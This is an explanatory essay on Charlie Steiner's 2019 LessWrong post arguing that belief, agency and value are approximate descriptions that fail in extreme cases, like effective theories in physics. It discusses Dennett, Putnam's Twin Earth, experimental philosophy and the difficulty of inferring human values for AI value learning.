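# Charlie Steiner's "Philosophy as low-energy approximation": values and agency as approximate descriptions

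## The ideas behind the post: effective theories, the intentional stance and value learning

Charlie Steiner published the short essay *Philosophy as low-energy approximation* on 5 February 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Steiner argues that belief, agency, value and the other concepts people use to describe one another resemble the approximate theories that physicists use for cold matter. These concepts describe people well in ordinary conditions but are not guaranteed to work in extreme ones. He wrote for readers who already knew some physics, Daniel Dennett's philosophy of mind, a blog post by Scott Alexander and a debate about how an AI system might learn what people value.

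### Effective theories

An effective theory predicts well within a limited range of conditions without describing the finer detail underneath. Steiner's first example is the atom, a nucleus with electrons around it. In hydrogen, the single electron can have only certain energies, and raising it from the lowest to the next takes 10.2 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). At room temperature, a typical collision between atoms delivers a few hundredths of an electronvolt, so in practice heat alone never raises the electron to the higher energy. The chance of finding it there is less than one in 10^170.

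Physicists say that the electron's motion is "frozen out" because its state never changes. The electron therefore doesn't make one collision differ from another, and physicists can calculate the pressure of the gas by treating each atom as a small ball with a mass, a position and a velocity. This approximation fails somewhere around ten thousand degrees, depending on the gas's density, when the electrons come loose from the atoms.

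Steiner's second example is the superconducting order parameter. A superconductor is a material that carries electric current without resistance below some critical temperature. A cubic centimetre of metal holds more than 10^22 mobile electrons, too many to follow one by one. In 1950 Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau replaced them with a single complex number at each point in the metal, the order parameter. Its size shows how much of the electron population is in the superconducting state, and is zero above the critical temperature. The current depends on how its phase (the angle of the complex number) changes from place to place. Ginzburg and Landau had this description seven years before John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained that the electrons form pairs, which shows that a good approximate description can come before the theory beneath it.

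Physicists have since turned this habit into a general method, which Rivat (2020), in *Representation and Realism in the Age of Effective Theories*, traces to particle and condensed matter physics in the 1970s and 1980s. The physicist Sean Carroll explains the particle-physics version in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Physicists choose a cutoff energy above the energies of interest. They then add up the influence of everything above the cutoff and include it in the coefficients of a new equation that mentions only what lies below. The coefficients depend on the cutoff in such a way that it cancels out of every prediction about low-energy particles. Very different high-energy theories can therefore lead to the same kind of low-energy theory, and a physicist can use the low-energy theory without knowing which high-energy theory is true.

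### Where an approximation stops working

The range of conditions in which one can rely on an approximate description is its domain of validity. The energy of a moving object makes a good worked example, because both the approximate formula and the better one are simple. Newton's mechanics gives a body of mass m and speed v a kinetic energy of ½mv². Einstein's special relativity gives (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For speeds well below c, one can expand Einstein's formula as a series:

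kinetic energy = ½mv² × (1 + ¾ v²/c² + further terms in v⁴/c⁴ and so on)

Newton's formula is the first term, and the second shows roughly how far off it is. For an airliner the correction is about one part in two trillion. At higher speeds the comparison runs like this, with energies in units of mc²:

| Speed | Newton | Relativity | Relativity ÷ Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 c | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 1.008 |
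| 0.5 c | 0.125 | 0.155 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 c | 0.405 | 1.294 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 c | 0.490 | 6.089 | 12.4 |

At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy gives a value 0.75% too low, which is fine for most purposes. At nine tenths, the true value is more than three times Newton's. The error grows gradually, so there is no sharp border, but an engineer who can accept a 1% error can use Newton's formula up to about 11.5% of the speed of light. So we can use physics to calculate both where this approximation fails and by how much.

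It can do so because physicists now have the better theory. Newton's formula alone gives an ordinary-looking number at 0.9 c. Carroll makes the same point about Newton's law of gravity, which fails where gravity is strong. The first sign of this failure was a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, but nobody in the eighteenth century could have worked out in advance that strong gravity would be the trouble. Only experiment could show whether the law failed there or for very weak forces, high speeds or antimatter. Carroll argues that an effective field theory, by contrast, specifies the energies at which it should hold. Rivat likewise writes that such theories have their limits "directly written in their mathematical structure".

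This difference matters for anyone who wants to apply the physics to people. Carroll mentions in passing that we may have a good idea how someone will behave in ordinary conditions and be less sure about extreme ones. That is plausible, but nobody has an equation for belief or desire with a cutoff in it, or a correction term for calculating how wrong the description is when conditions differ from everyday life by a given amount. In that respect, our concepts for describing people look more like Newton's gravity before Einstein than like a modern effective theory. We can suspect that their domain is limited without being able to say where it ends.

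Rivat also draws a lesson for philosophers similar to Steiner's. Philosophers of physics have tended to treat each successful theory as a "little theory of everything" and ask what the world would be like if it were exactly true. Rivat finds it odd to draw conclusions from a theory in conditions where everyone knows it is unreliable, and proposes calling its descriptions approximately true relative to a particular range of physical scales. On this view, having a limited range does not make atoms and order parameters any less real.

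### Dennett's intentional stance

The approximation that prompted Steiner's essay comes from psychology. In "True Believers" (1981), which became a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from its physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing its mechanism. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player routinely uses this stance against a computer. The player cannot trace the circuits, but can usually guess that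 the machine will take an unprotected queen.

Dennett claims that to have beliefs is simply to be a system much of whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. This definition doesn't include everything. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but this wouldn't help us predict anything about the lectern that we couldn't predict anyway. With people, and to some extent chess computers, the strategy lets us predict far more than we otherwise could.

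Dennett thinks beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. He imagines Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every finger movement and vocal vibration a stockbroker makes as he telephones an order for 500 shares. If they do not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, Dennett says, they have missed something real.

"Real Patterns" (1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett prints several pictures of alternating blocks of black and white dots, all made by the same rule but each corrupted with a different amount of random noise. When 1% of the dots are wrong, one can describe the picture briefly by giving the rule and listing the exceptions, but at 50% one has to list every dot. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full dot-by-dot listing, whether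 or not anyone has found it. Beliefs and desires pass this test because they compress an unmanageable amount of physical detail into something a person can use, though with some errors.

Two observers can choose different patterns in the same noisy data, each tolerating different errors in exchange for simplicity. Dennett accepts that two people might therefore attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which set of beliefs is correct. Because this is only a mild realism about beliefs, Steiner can use the intentional stance as a description that works but need not work everywhere.

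### Alexander's "High Energy Ethics"

Steiner begins his essay by disagreeing with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander's 2015 post, originally titled "High Energy Ethics" and later "Extremism in Thought Experiments is No Vice", defends the use of horrible imaginary cases in moral philosophy. He was responding to a speech by Phil Robertson, a star of the television show *Duck Dynasty*, that had caused an uproar. Robertson argued that there can be no right or wrong without a divine lawgiver. He imagined two intruders who murder an atheist's family in front of him and then taunt him that, on his own view, they have done nothing wrong. Alexander replied that Robertson was "doing moral philosophy exactly right", and The Gospel Coalition's *How Not to Argue* quotes his reply at length.

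Alexander starts from a dispute between Immanuel Kant, who held that lying is always wrong, and Benjamin Constant, who replied with the case of a murderer at the door who asks where your friend is hiding. Alexander treats this as a test between two hypotheses about someone who agrees with Kant. Either that person describes their own thinking correctly and will condemn every lie, or they are mistaken about it and would approve of lying in some cases. Telling which is true requires the strongest possible case for lying, so that even slight sympathy for it shows up. Alexander thinks Constant should have gone further and used a mad scientist about to kill everyone on Earth, or a demon who would torture them all forever. If the person's "hidden algorithm" permits lies when enough is at stake, such a case will expose it. Mild cases are useless here because hardly anyone has a clear intuition about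 whether a thousand stubbed toes are worse than one broken leg.

Steiner summarises the idea by comparing it to the LHC, where physicists smash protons together to learn something fundamental. The comparison contains two separate thoughts. In Alexander's reasoning about Kant, the judgement is a signal already in the person but too faint to read, and the extreme case amplifies it. But a collider also produces particles that were not inside the protons beforehand. Steiner disagrees with Alexander about whether a monstrous thought experiment amplifies an existing judgement or creates a new one.

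In *Link to Blog Post*, an early LessWrong thread about the post, one commenter complained that Robertson's words were framed as a thought experiment but that his audience correctly heard an attack on atheists. Another thought the philosophical point was still sound, since it is easy to deny morality in the abstract and much harder when faced with a vivid example. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, agreed with Alexander about extreme cases but thought this one lacked emotional distance. Someone who has to picture crimes against their own family is more likely to feel revulsion than to think carefully about principles. If that is right, making a case more extreme can change the reaction it was meant to measure, which is a problem for the amplifier picture.

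### Value learning in early 2019

Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer what people value and act on it. It grew out of the difficulty of writing goals down. In 2016, for example, OpenAI described a program that had learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by circling through the same targets instead of finishing the race. If people cannot write a correct goal by hand, perhaps a machine can work one out from data about people.

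*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding form of this hope. It is part of a sequence by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that ended on 3 February 2019, two days before Steiner's essay. The aim is to learn one explicit utility function, a rule that gives every possible history of the world a number, higher for better histories. The AI system then picks the behaviour with the highest expected number. Shah assumes this set-up without defending it, but notes that people often justify it with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as though maximising the expected value of some such function.

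The method is close to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. Much work on the inverse problem only tries to imitate people, so at best it matches them. The ambitious version has to capture "what humans care about" well enough for a more capable system to do better than people could alone.

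To do better than people, the system has to identify which of their actions were mistakes. Suppose a smoker says every January that she wants to quit, and never does. She may value quitting but lack willpower, or she may value smoking and say what others like to hear. Her behaviour fits both accounts, so a machine has to assume one of them to help her. Shah calls such an assumption a mistake model, and in the comments he uses the idea to identify what a proposal relies on. One commenter suggested that the AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. Shah took this proposal to assume that people are right about how they want their lives to go during that time, but may be wrong about everything else. He added that there are other useful ways of thinking about the problem that the idea of mistake models does not capture.

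Shah simplifies the problem by allowing unlimited computing power and data, including data on what a person would do in any simulated environment, with false memories to match. This is meant to remove practical difficulties such as distributional shift, where something learned under one set of conditions goes wrong under another. A commenter replied that the difficulty remains, because someone given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so the simulations may not add up to one consistent function. Shah suggested starting every simulation from the person as they are now, with their real memories. But he conceded that for anyone who accepts the commenter's premise, the framework of finding a true human utility function "is doomed", whatever the method of learning.

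The same discussion turned to whether a true utility function exists at all, since people make contradictory choices, which violates the conditions of the theorem. Shah answered that one could in principle rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a function that makes that sequence optimal, so the function exists as long as the ranking does. A commenter found this no clearer than the original phrase, because it depends on what "best" means, and anyone drawing up the ranking would have to make many hard judgement calls with no independent standard to check them against. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively, and held that there is in principle some best way to make those calls.

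Shah himself thought that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. Steiner's essay mentions the subject only in its last line, where he leaves the applications to value learning, "for now", as an exercise for the reader.

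## February 2019: the post's argument and the first objections

Steiner's essay is short, and he makes several of its steps in passing. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. People are physical systems. A human body is a collection of atoms that follows physical law, in more detail than anyone can track.
2. "Agent", "belief" and "meaning" are parts of models that predict such systems using a manageable number of quantities. Dennett's intentional stance is Steiner's favourite example.
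3. These models work because of regularities in the world that physical law does not guarantee.
4. So the models will fail in some physical situations, and the psychological properties we ascribe to people make sense only inside the models.
5. A thought experiment that pushes people's intuitions to extremes takes a model outside its domain of validity. It produces "junk" instead of deep access to what people really mean.

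Most of this is hard to dispute for anyone who thinks people are made of atoms, except the second half of step 4, which was attacked in the comments. Step 5 is less well supported. The commenter Signer mentioned that the agent model plainly fails for a human body in a vacuum, which does not act like an agent with interesting goals. But someone reading a thought experiment is in ordinary conditions, where talk of beliefs and desires describes them as well as ever. If anything is being used outside the range where it works, it is the concept the reader applies to the imagined case, because that case may be unlike any in which they learned to use the concept.

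The essay does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure. In the comments, Steiner settles on the failure of concepts. He writes that we may think using an approximation that does not extend to all possible situations, in which case asking what we really think about extreme ones is "a wrong question". This is a better argument, but it needs its own evidence, because we cannot infer which imagined cases our concepts can handle from the fact that bodies stop being agents in a vacuum.

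Another commenter, MrMind, had reached a similar view from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on ethics. MrMind argued that if morality is a set of mental computations that evolution left in most people, its failure in extreme situations is about as interesting as people's inability to factor long numbers in their heads. The comparison doesn't quite support Steiner, because a long number has factors whether or not anyone can find them, while Steiner suspects that some questions about what we value have no answer.

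### The question Steiner would ask instead

Steiner thinks that when people consider beliefs, meanings and references, they naturally ask, "what is the true essence of this thing?" He would rather ask which approximate model of the world includes the thing as a basic object. For belief, one could answer with the intentional stance, then describe what it predicts and which regularities it depends on. This answer doesn't require belief to have an exact nature that holds in every imaginable case.

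He also compares two kinds of philosopher to two kinds of physicist. Particle physicists explain ordinary behaviour by strange building blocks, while superconductor physicists explain strange behaviour by ordinary ones. Steiner prefers philosophers who work like superconductor physicists, treating humanity as the unusual thing and atoms as the ordinary material. The commenter TAG asked whether "high-energy philosophy" therefore meant any search for what exists at the most basic level. TAG noted that physicalists search for that too, and think they have found it in quarks and electrons.

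Steiner replied that by high-energy philosophy he didn't mean looking for what is ontologically basic, which he calls thinking you're like a particle physicist. He claims that this search isn't bad in itself but goes wrong pretty reliably when people apply it to mental objects. High-energy philosophy is the belief that extreme thought experiments show what we "really think", because our everyday thoughts are too cluttered to show it. Either can occur without the other. A neuroscientist might look for the physical basis of belief without inventing any strange cases, and Alexander used thought experiments about demons and mad scientists without supposing that moral judgements are ontologically basic.

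Steiner does accept that a single counterexample, even a slightly extreme one, can refute a rule such as Kant's that you should never lie. He denies only that refuting wrong theories this way shows that some right theory would survive every case. It is not obvious that his argument allows even this use of extreme cases. If our intuition about lying to a murderer at the door is unreliable, a Kantian can blame the intuition rather than the rule. One contrary judgement is enough to refute Kant's rule if we read it as a description of what people judge, but the claim that lying really is always wrong is harder to refute this way.

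### Twin Earth

The only case outside ethics that Steiner discusses is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth. Steiner describes it as an attempt to analyse belief, or "aboutness", by imagining another Earth that periodically exchanges people with ours. This is not quite what Putnam did in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam wanted to know what fixes the meaning of a word like "water". He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same in both places, but would change their minds after analysing the liquid.

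Putnam then goes back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double think and feel exactly alike, yet Putnam holds that one uses "water" for H2O and the other for XYZ. The contents of a speaker's head therefore don't settle what the word refers to. In *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, Martí states the general view that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what the speaker's words refer to. The regular exchange of people comes from later versions, in which Tyler Burge and others imagined switching someone between planets and asked whether that person could know their own thoughts. Philosophers also extended the argument from words to beliefs. Steiner's description fits this later literature better than it fits Putnam's paper.

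The difference matters because water has a chemical composition, so asking about its underlying nature was a good question, and chemists answered it. A complaint about people who look for "the true nature of believing" does not apply to people who look for the true nature of water. Steiner's suspicion of essences still has some merit. Putnam later distanced himself from Saul Kripke's belief in them, but *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without essences, Putnam's theory cannot support his intuition about Twin Earth.

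Researchers have also tested how ordinary speakers classify such liquids and other natural kinds. The three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found that people give weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and that their judgements come in degrees. On Earth the two nearly always go together, so one word covers both and nobody has to decide which counts. The results are roughly what one would expect if "water" were an approximate concept with no exact rule behind it. But the answers are still informative, because they are orderly and show which features the concept depends on, which is hard to see when those features occur together. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) is closer to Steiner's view, and faults earlier experiments on reference for using fantastical stories or words the participants didn't know.

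Dennett used a thought experiment similar to Twin Earth to argue for a conclusion Steiner would like. In *The Intentional Stance*, he imagines moving an American soft-drink machine to Panama, where it accepts a local coin that it can't distinguish from a US quarter. Dennett thinks the owners' use of the machine determines whether it is mistaking the coin for a quarter or correctly recognising the local coin, and that no deeper fact settles the matter. So an odd case can teach us that a concept doesn't always give a definite answer, provided we don't insist that it must.

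### How far the physics carries over

In physics, situations can be ordered by energy, and a theory that fails at one energy is usually suspect at higher ones. Steiner's extreme cases can't be ordered this way, because "high energy" can mean high stakes, strong emotion, rarity or physical impossibility, and a case can have a lot of one and none of another. His examples from ethics include people dying, incest and the extinction of humanity. Twin Earth involves no deaths and upsets nobody but may be chemically impossible, while the murderer at the door is frightening but possible. Without a common scale, we can't say which of two thought experiments is more extreme, let alone how large an error to expect.

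Newton's and Einstein's formulas both give a figure for kinetic energy, so the error in Newton's is the difference between the two. Someone who could calculate the motion of every atom could, in principle, measure errors in predicting a person's behaviour in a similar way, by counting how often "she wants coffee, so she'll go to the kitchen" turned out wrong. But atoms have masses, charges and positions, not values, so no calculation about them gives a more accurate figure for how much she *ought* to count as valuing coffee over sleep.

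This could be taken as a point in Steiner's favour. A single atom in a gas has no temperature, and physicists don't look for one. Temperature describes large collections of atoms, and outside suitable conditions the question of what the temperature is has no answer. If value is like temperature, we shouldn't expect every question about value to have an answer either. But physicists can explain temperature in terms of moving atoms, and can use that explanation to work out when the concept will fail. Nobody has done this for value, so the analogy can't show that a particular thought experiment has gone past the limits of the concept. Steiner returned to the problem of finding those limits in later posts.

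In 2022, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, used the same idea from physics for a different purpose. He proposed that deontology (ethics based on rules) and virtue ethics (ethics based on character) are often effective theories of consequentialism (the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences). People can't calculate all the consequences of their actions, so a rule against lying or a habit of honesty may give better results than trying to calculate them, much as a gunner with a pocket calculator does better with Newtonian mechanics than with quantum mechanics. When a clever calculation favors breaking a sensible rule, Kulveit takes this as a sign that the calculation probably left something out.

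Kulveit treats consequentialism as the more complete theory and rules as approximations to it. Both answer the question of what to do, so one can at least ask how far a rule departs from the best act, and an extreme case may show where the rule needs a correction. Steiner's version has no such comparison, and he could not accept Kulveit's, since he thinks the lesson of Alexander's post is that "every neat ethical theory breaks down in some high energy situation". Someone who rejects consequentialism will also see no reason to treat honesty as an approximation to it. Even Kulveit does not claim to have a working method for deciding when to use each theory. He says that physicists rely on a good deal of unspoken judgement for this, and that people doing ethics probably have to as well.

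### TAG's objections

The longest exchange under the post was with TAG, who first objected that Putnam might just have been trying to find a good model, and that anyone who accuses philosophers of taking models too literally needs firm examples. Steiner had promised an example for every useful model of human behaviour, and TAG replied, "Go on, then." Steiner did not answer this comment, though his account of Twin Earth gave TAG some grounds for the complaint.

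TAG then asked why extreme cases couldn't help to find the right theory as well as refute wrong ones. If theories based on rules, virtues and consequences each go wrong somewhere, TAG suggested, perhaps we need an ethics that combines their strengths. Steiner answered that the question of which ethical theory is correct may have no answer, since people may not have values that cover every physically possible case. A simple model that assumes they do can help predict their behavior, but only in a limited range of cases. TAG replied that the question might have an answer, and that a negative result is still information. TAG was right about negative results, since the failure of Newton's theory to explain Mercury's orbit helped physicists find a better theory. Steiner might also be right that no complete ethical theory exists, but he had shown only that this is possible, and someone has to try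 to build one to find out.

Steiner also said that a paradigm lets us identify which negative results are merely noise. That is true in established sciences, but he had no such paradigm for ethics and gave no rule for telling noise from discovery. He offered negative utilitarians, who hold that reducing suffering matters far more than increasing happiness or is all that matters, as a warning. In his view, they kept looking for The Answer until they found one they couldn't refute, "and look where that got them". The usual complaint about their theory is that it seems to justify painlessly destroying the world, but that complaint is itself an intuition about a very extreme case. If such intuitions are junk, the warning loses most of its force. Steiner conceded that he was not absolutely against thought experiments, but he objected to them as a research methodology.

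TAG's best objection was that we can fault a model for what it leaves out. One physicist can object that another's model omits friction without believing that friction is fundamental or has an essence. A spherical cow is a bad model of a cow because we can see that cows have legs. So when we ask which model has a thing as a basic object, we also have to ask whether that model has left anything out. Otherwise we could excuse any model, however crude. Steiner never answered this directly, and I don't think his position gives him a reason to resist it.

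TAG had in mind the hard problem of consciousness, which asks why the physical activity of a brain comes with experience, such as the look of red. Steiner rejects most versions of the problem. He compares it to asking how a body that is only approximately an agent can generate the exact agent I know I am inside. He thinks there need be no exact agent. In his view, saying that someone sees red means that their atoms are in a state that plays the part of "seeing red" in our everyday model of that person. If, in that model, seeing red makes the person more likely to remember camping as a child, then red light makes the atoms more likely to enter the state that corresponds to that memory.

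TAG replied that this explains what seeing red does but leaves out the experience itself. Physicists can explain heat as a high-level phenomenon and predict how it behaves, TAG argued, but nobody has a comparable theory of experience. Steiner answered that even if epiphenomenalism were true, and experiences existed but had no physical effects, we would need a separate physical explanation of why TAG's body types comments insisting that it really sees red. That explanation would work equally well without any experiences, so Steiner concluded that nobody should be absolutely confident of having experiences in the epiphenomenalist sense.

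Steiner's argument works against a confident epiphenomenalist, but TAG wasn't one. TAG pointed out that if experiences are identical to arrangements of atoms, they have the same causal powers as those atoms, and pains do cause people to say "ouch". Steiner's argument also relies on imagining a creature that has no such experiences and argues online that it does, which is at least as far from ordinary life as Twin Earth.

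Leaving out friction produces wrong predictions, so Steiner could have extended that example by asking what his model of a person gets wrong by leaving out experience. TAG would presumably have said that seeing red is itself an observation, like seeing that a cow has legs. When another commenter, dxu, asked for evidence beyond a subjective feeling of certainty, TAG said that nobody can demonstrate subjective experience objectively, and that demanding this biases the discussion. Steiner put his chance of having solved the hard problem at about 95%, and agreed that the two of them were rehashing standard arguments.

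TAG was right that Steiner had tied a plausible claim about agents to a much more contentious claim about experience, and the distinction matters for the rest of his project. A person can think that agency and value are approximate descriptions without thinking that this resolves the hard problem of consciousness. Signer could say when a body stops acting like an agent and, in principle, why, but found it harder to do the same for consciousness.

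### Machery and the experiments on unusual cases

The philosopher Edouard Machery had already made a similar complaint about thought experiments in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), based on experimental data rather than an analogy with physics. He attacks what he calls the method of cases, in which philosophers describe a situation, judge what is true in it, and use that judgement to test a general claim. Twin Earth and the trolley problem are among his standard examples. He argues that irrelevant factors, such as the order in which people read the cases, influence judgements in most of the cases that experimenters have examined. He concludes that those judgements are unreliable, that the same is plausibly true of most philosophical cases, and that philosophers should suspend judgement about any case not known to be an exception.

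Machery thinks people are pretty good at telling right from wrong, or knowledge from ignorance, in usual circumstances, but that philosophical cases tend to have "disturbing properties" that make judgement less reliable. The cases are unusual, they separate features that normally go together, and their incidental details get mixed up with the point at issue. This is close to the idea of a domain of validity, and it is more specific about the limits of that domain than Steiner's post is. But calling a judgement unreliable normally implies that there is something to be right or wrong about, and Steiner suspects there may not be.

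In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman report an experiment of the kind Machery relies on. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two stories, in random order, about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, which everyone read, someone can save the five by sending the boxcar down another track, but one person there will die. The second story was either Push, where someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or Drop, where someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

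| Story | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Among those who read Switch before Push, 24% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. The order affected philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these problems, about as much as everyone else. Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and think about other versions of the story, but this didn't reduce the effect.

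So the order of the cases affects judgements, even among trained philosophers. It is less clear that extremity is the cause. Push is the most violent of the three stories and got the worst ratings, yet its rating moved least, while Switch is the mildest and moved by a full point. That is closer to what Alexander would predict, since he thinks mild cases give faint readings and strong ones give clear readings. The same participants also chose between public health programmes for a disease expected to kill 800 people. Across this story and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79% of philosophers took the riskier option when the question described the outcomes as deaths, against 32% when it described them as lives saved. These cases are much less strange than Twin Earth, yet the wording still affected the answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not compare unusual moral cases with everyday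 ones, so their results can't show that judgement gets worse as cases get stranger.

Other philosophers have also objected to Machery's argument. In *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, Hawke and Schoonen (2020) defend a family of cases about knowledge that Edmund Gettier made famous. In their main example, Paul's wife is late home, so he phones a hospital, which tells him that it has admitted a woman with her name. The patient is someone else, but by coincidence his wife is in a different hospital. Paul has a justified true belief that his wife is in hospital, but most people say he doesn't know it. In surveys across 23 countries and 16 languages, between 70% and 90% of respondents agreed.

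Agreement varies between Gettier cases. In one study, 85% gave the standard answer about Paul, compared with 63% about someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. Hawke and Schoonen reply that these cases differ in more than incidental details, and that the best explanation for such wide agreement about Paul is that people judge his case correctly. They also divide his story into two parts. A man who hears about the wrong Mary Jones learns nothing about his wife, and a man who believes his wife is in hospital is right if she is there. People judge situations like each of these all the time, even if the two rarely occur together.

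For Steiner, this means that an ordinary concept can clearly apply to a very unusual case. Hawke and Schoonen are less confident in thought experiments that suspend the laws of nature, and they apply a limited version of Machery's scepticism to philosophers' more ambitious claims about what must be true in every possible situation. A claim to know what people value in every possible physical situation would be similarly ambitious.

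## Later in 2019: human wants as descriptions that depend on circumstances

On 15 March 2019, Steiner posted his own answer to the problem of value learning, which he had left to his readers as an exercise less than six weeks earlier. He wrote that humans aren't agents, in the same way that a thermostat isn't one.

### From the thermostat to heroin

Steiner's thermostat has one temperature sensor, one dial and one output, which runs the furnace whenever the sensor reads below the setting. We can predict it quite well by supposing that it wants the house at the temperature on the dial. But if someone blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the thermostat does nothing about them. It heats the downstairs to the set temperature and lets the bedrooms go cold, as if it had only wanted a warm downstairs.

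Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these the thermostat really wanted. Someone who knows the wiring has all the facts, and the wanting was part of a model they found convenient. We can repair the model to work in more houses, but each repair makes it more mechanical. Eventually the thermostat "wants" to raise its output signal whenever one voltage is lower than another, and we might as well drop the word and use physics.

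He then applies this to himself, saying that in the environment where humans evolved, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If he is offered Doritos, he eats those, so a model that covers both environments has to be something like "Charlie wants things that taste good". If heroin is pumped into his brain, he will act as if he wants more heroin, which we can predict from anatomy and chemistry but not from his tastes. On Steiner's account, the fruit-and-vegetables model failed because the environment had moved outside the model's domain of validity, not because Doritos satisfy his True Values better than berries do. He thinks no level of description is the one "at which the True Values live".

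The choice of level matters once a machine acts on it. A machine that stocks Steiner's kitchen would buy apples on one description and Doritos on the other. The second predicts his behaviour in more places, but that hardly shows he would want the machine to use it, and the chemical description predicts his behaviour in more places still. Steiner made a similar point in the comments, where he wrote that if we want to extend our everyday notion of "our values", we should be very confident that a simple description in terms of chemistry won't be a good extension. So a machine can't find out what people value just by looking for the description that predicts their behaviour in the most places.

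A commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires. For example, someone addicted to heroin may want more of it and also wish they didn't. The commenter concluded that a good model of our desires must include our ability to examine them, which makes the problem much harder. Steiner mostly agreed, but said that introspection is better at producing talk than a utility function over states of the universe. He added that no separate part of the brain does the introspecting, so a model that treats introspection as a separate part is another approximation with choices built in.

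### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

As with the smoker who never quits, we can explain the thermostat's behaviour by assuming a mistake instead of a different goal. We could say that it wants the whole house warm and wrongly believes that every room is as warm as the one with its sensor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how far assumed mistakes can be traded against assumed goals.

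They split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π perfectly, including what the person would do in every situation, then looks for pairs of p and R where p(R) = π. Every possible reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π. The observer already knows all the behaviour there is, so the problem remains even with the unlimited data that Shah assumed for ambitious value learning.

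The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. They define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair explains the behaviour exactly as well as the original, and reversing two signs adds very little to the program. Here is the result for two people who are each offered a piece of chocolate:

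| Person | Reward for eating it | Reward for declining | Chooses the option with | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, dislikes chocolate | −1 | 0 | the highest reward | declines |
| Perfectly irrational, likes chocolate | +1 | 0 | the lowest reward | declines |

Asking them doesn't help, because speech is behaviour too, and the second person also says "no, thank you, I can't stand chocolate". A machine that settled on the second row would give plenty of chocolate to someone who hates it.

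Nobody believes the second row, even though it fits the data no worse and isn't much more complicated. Other absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person has no preferences and just happens to do π. In another, the person is perfectly rational and always wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any sensible account is more complicated than these. It has to include the details of people's biases and the size of each one. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

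The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could make the sensible account the simplest one by inventing a language that expresses it in a single character, but they would have to know that account first.

This result is weaker than Steiner's claim. Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition" that the observer can't identify, so their result allows for True Values that behaviour doesn't reveal, whereas Steiner denies that there are any. In practice, both views lead to similar advice. Armstrong and Mindermann say the machine needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Steiner says the machine will learn to tell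 a certain kind of story about humans, and may have to learn from humans how they tell it.

### Wanting and "Really" wanting

One commenter on the March post thought that Steiner couldn't do without agents so easily, because anyone who builds an AI system wants something from it and is therefore an agent with respect to that thing. The commenter imagined someone saying that it would be *bad* to build an AI that assumes humans want things, and argued that this person could explain "bad" only in terms of what people want.

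Steiner replied that he accepted the ordinary idea of wanting. "Humans want things" refers to a useful class of models, and he uses them. He denied what he called Really Wanting, which would require a single privileged function from a person's physical state to what that person wants. When he says something would be bad, he means bad by what he "contingently" wants, according to how he is modelling himself at the moment. A machine could learn that model, but the result wouldn't be unique, because he has several models of himself and all of them are vague and fallible.

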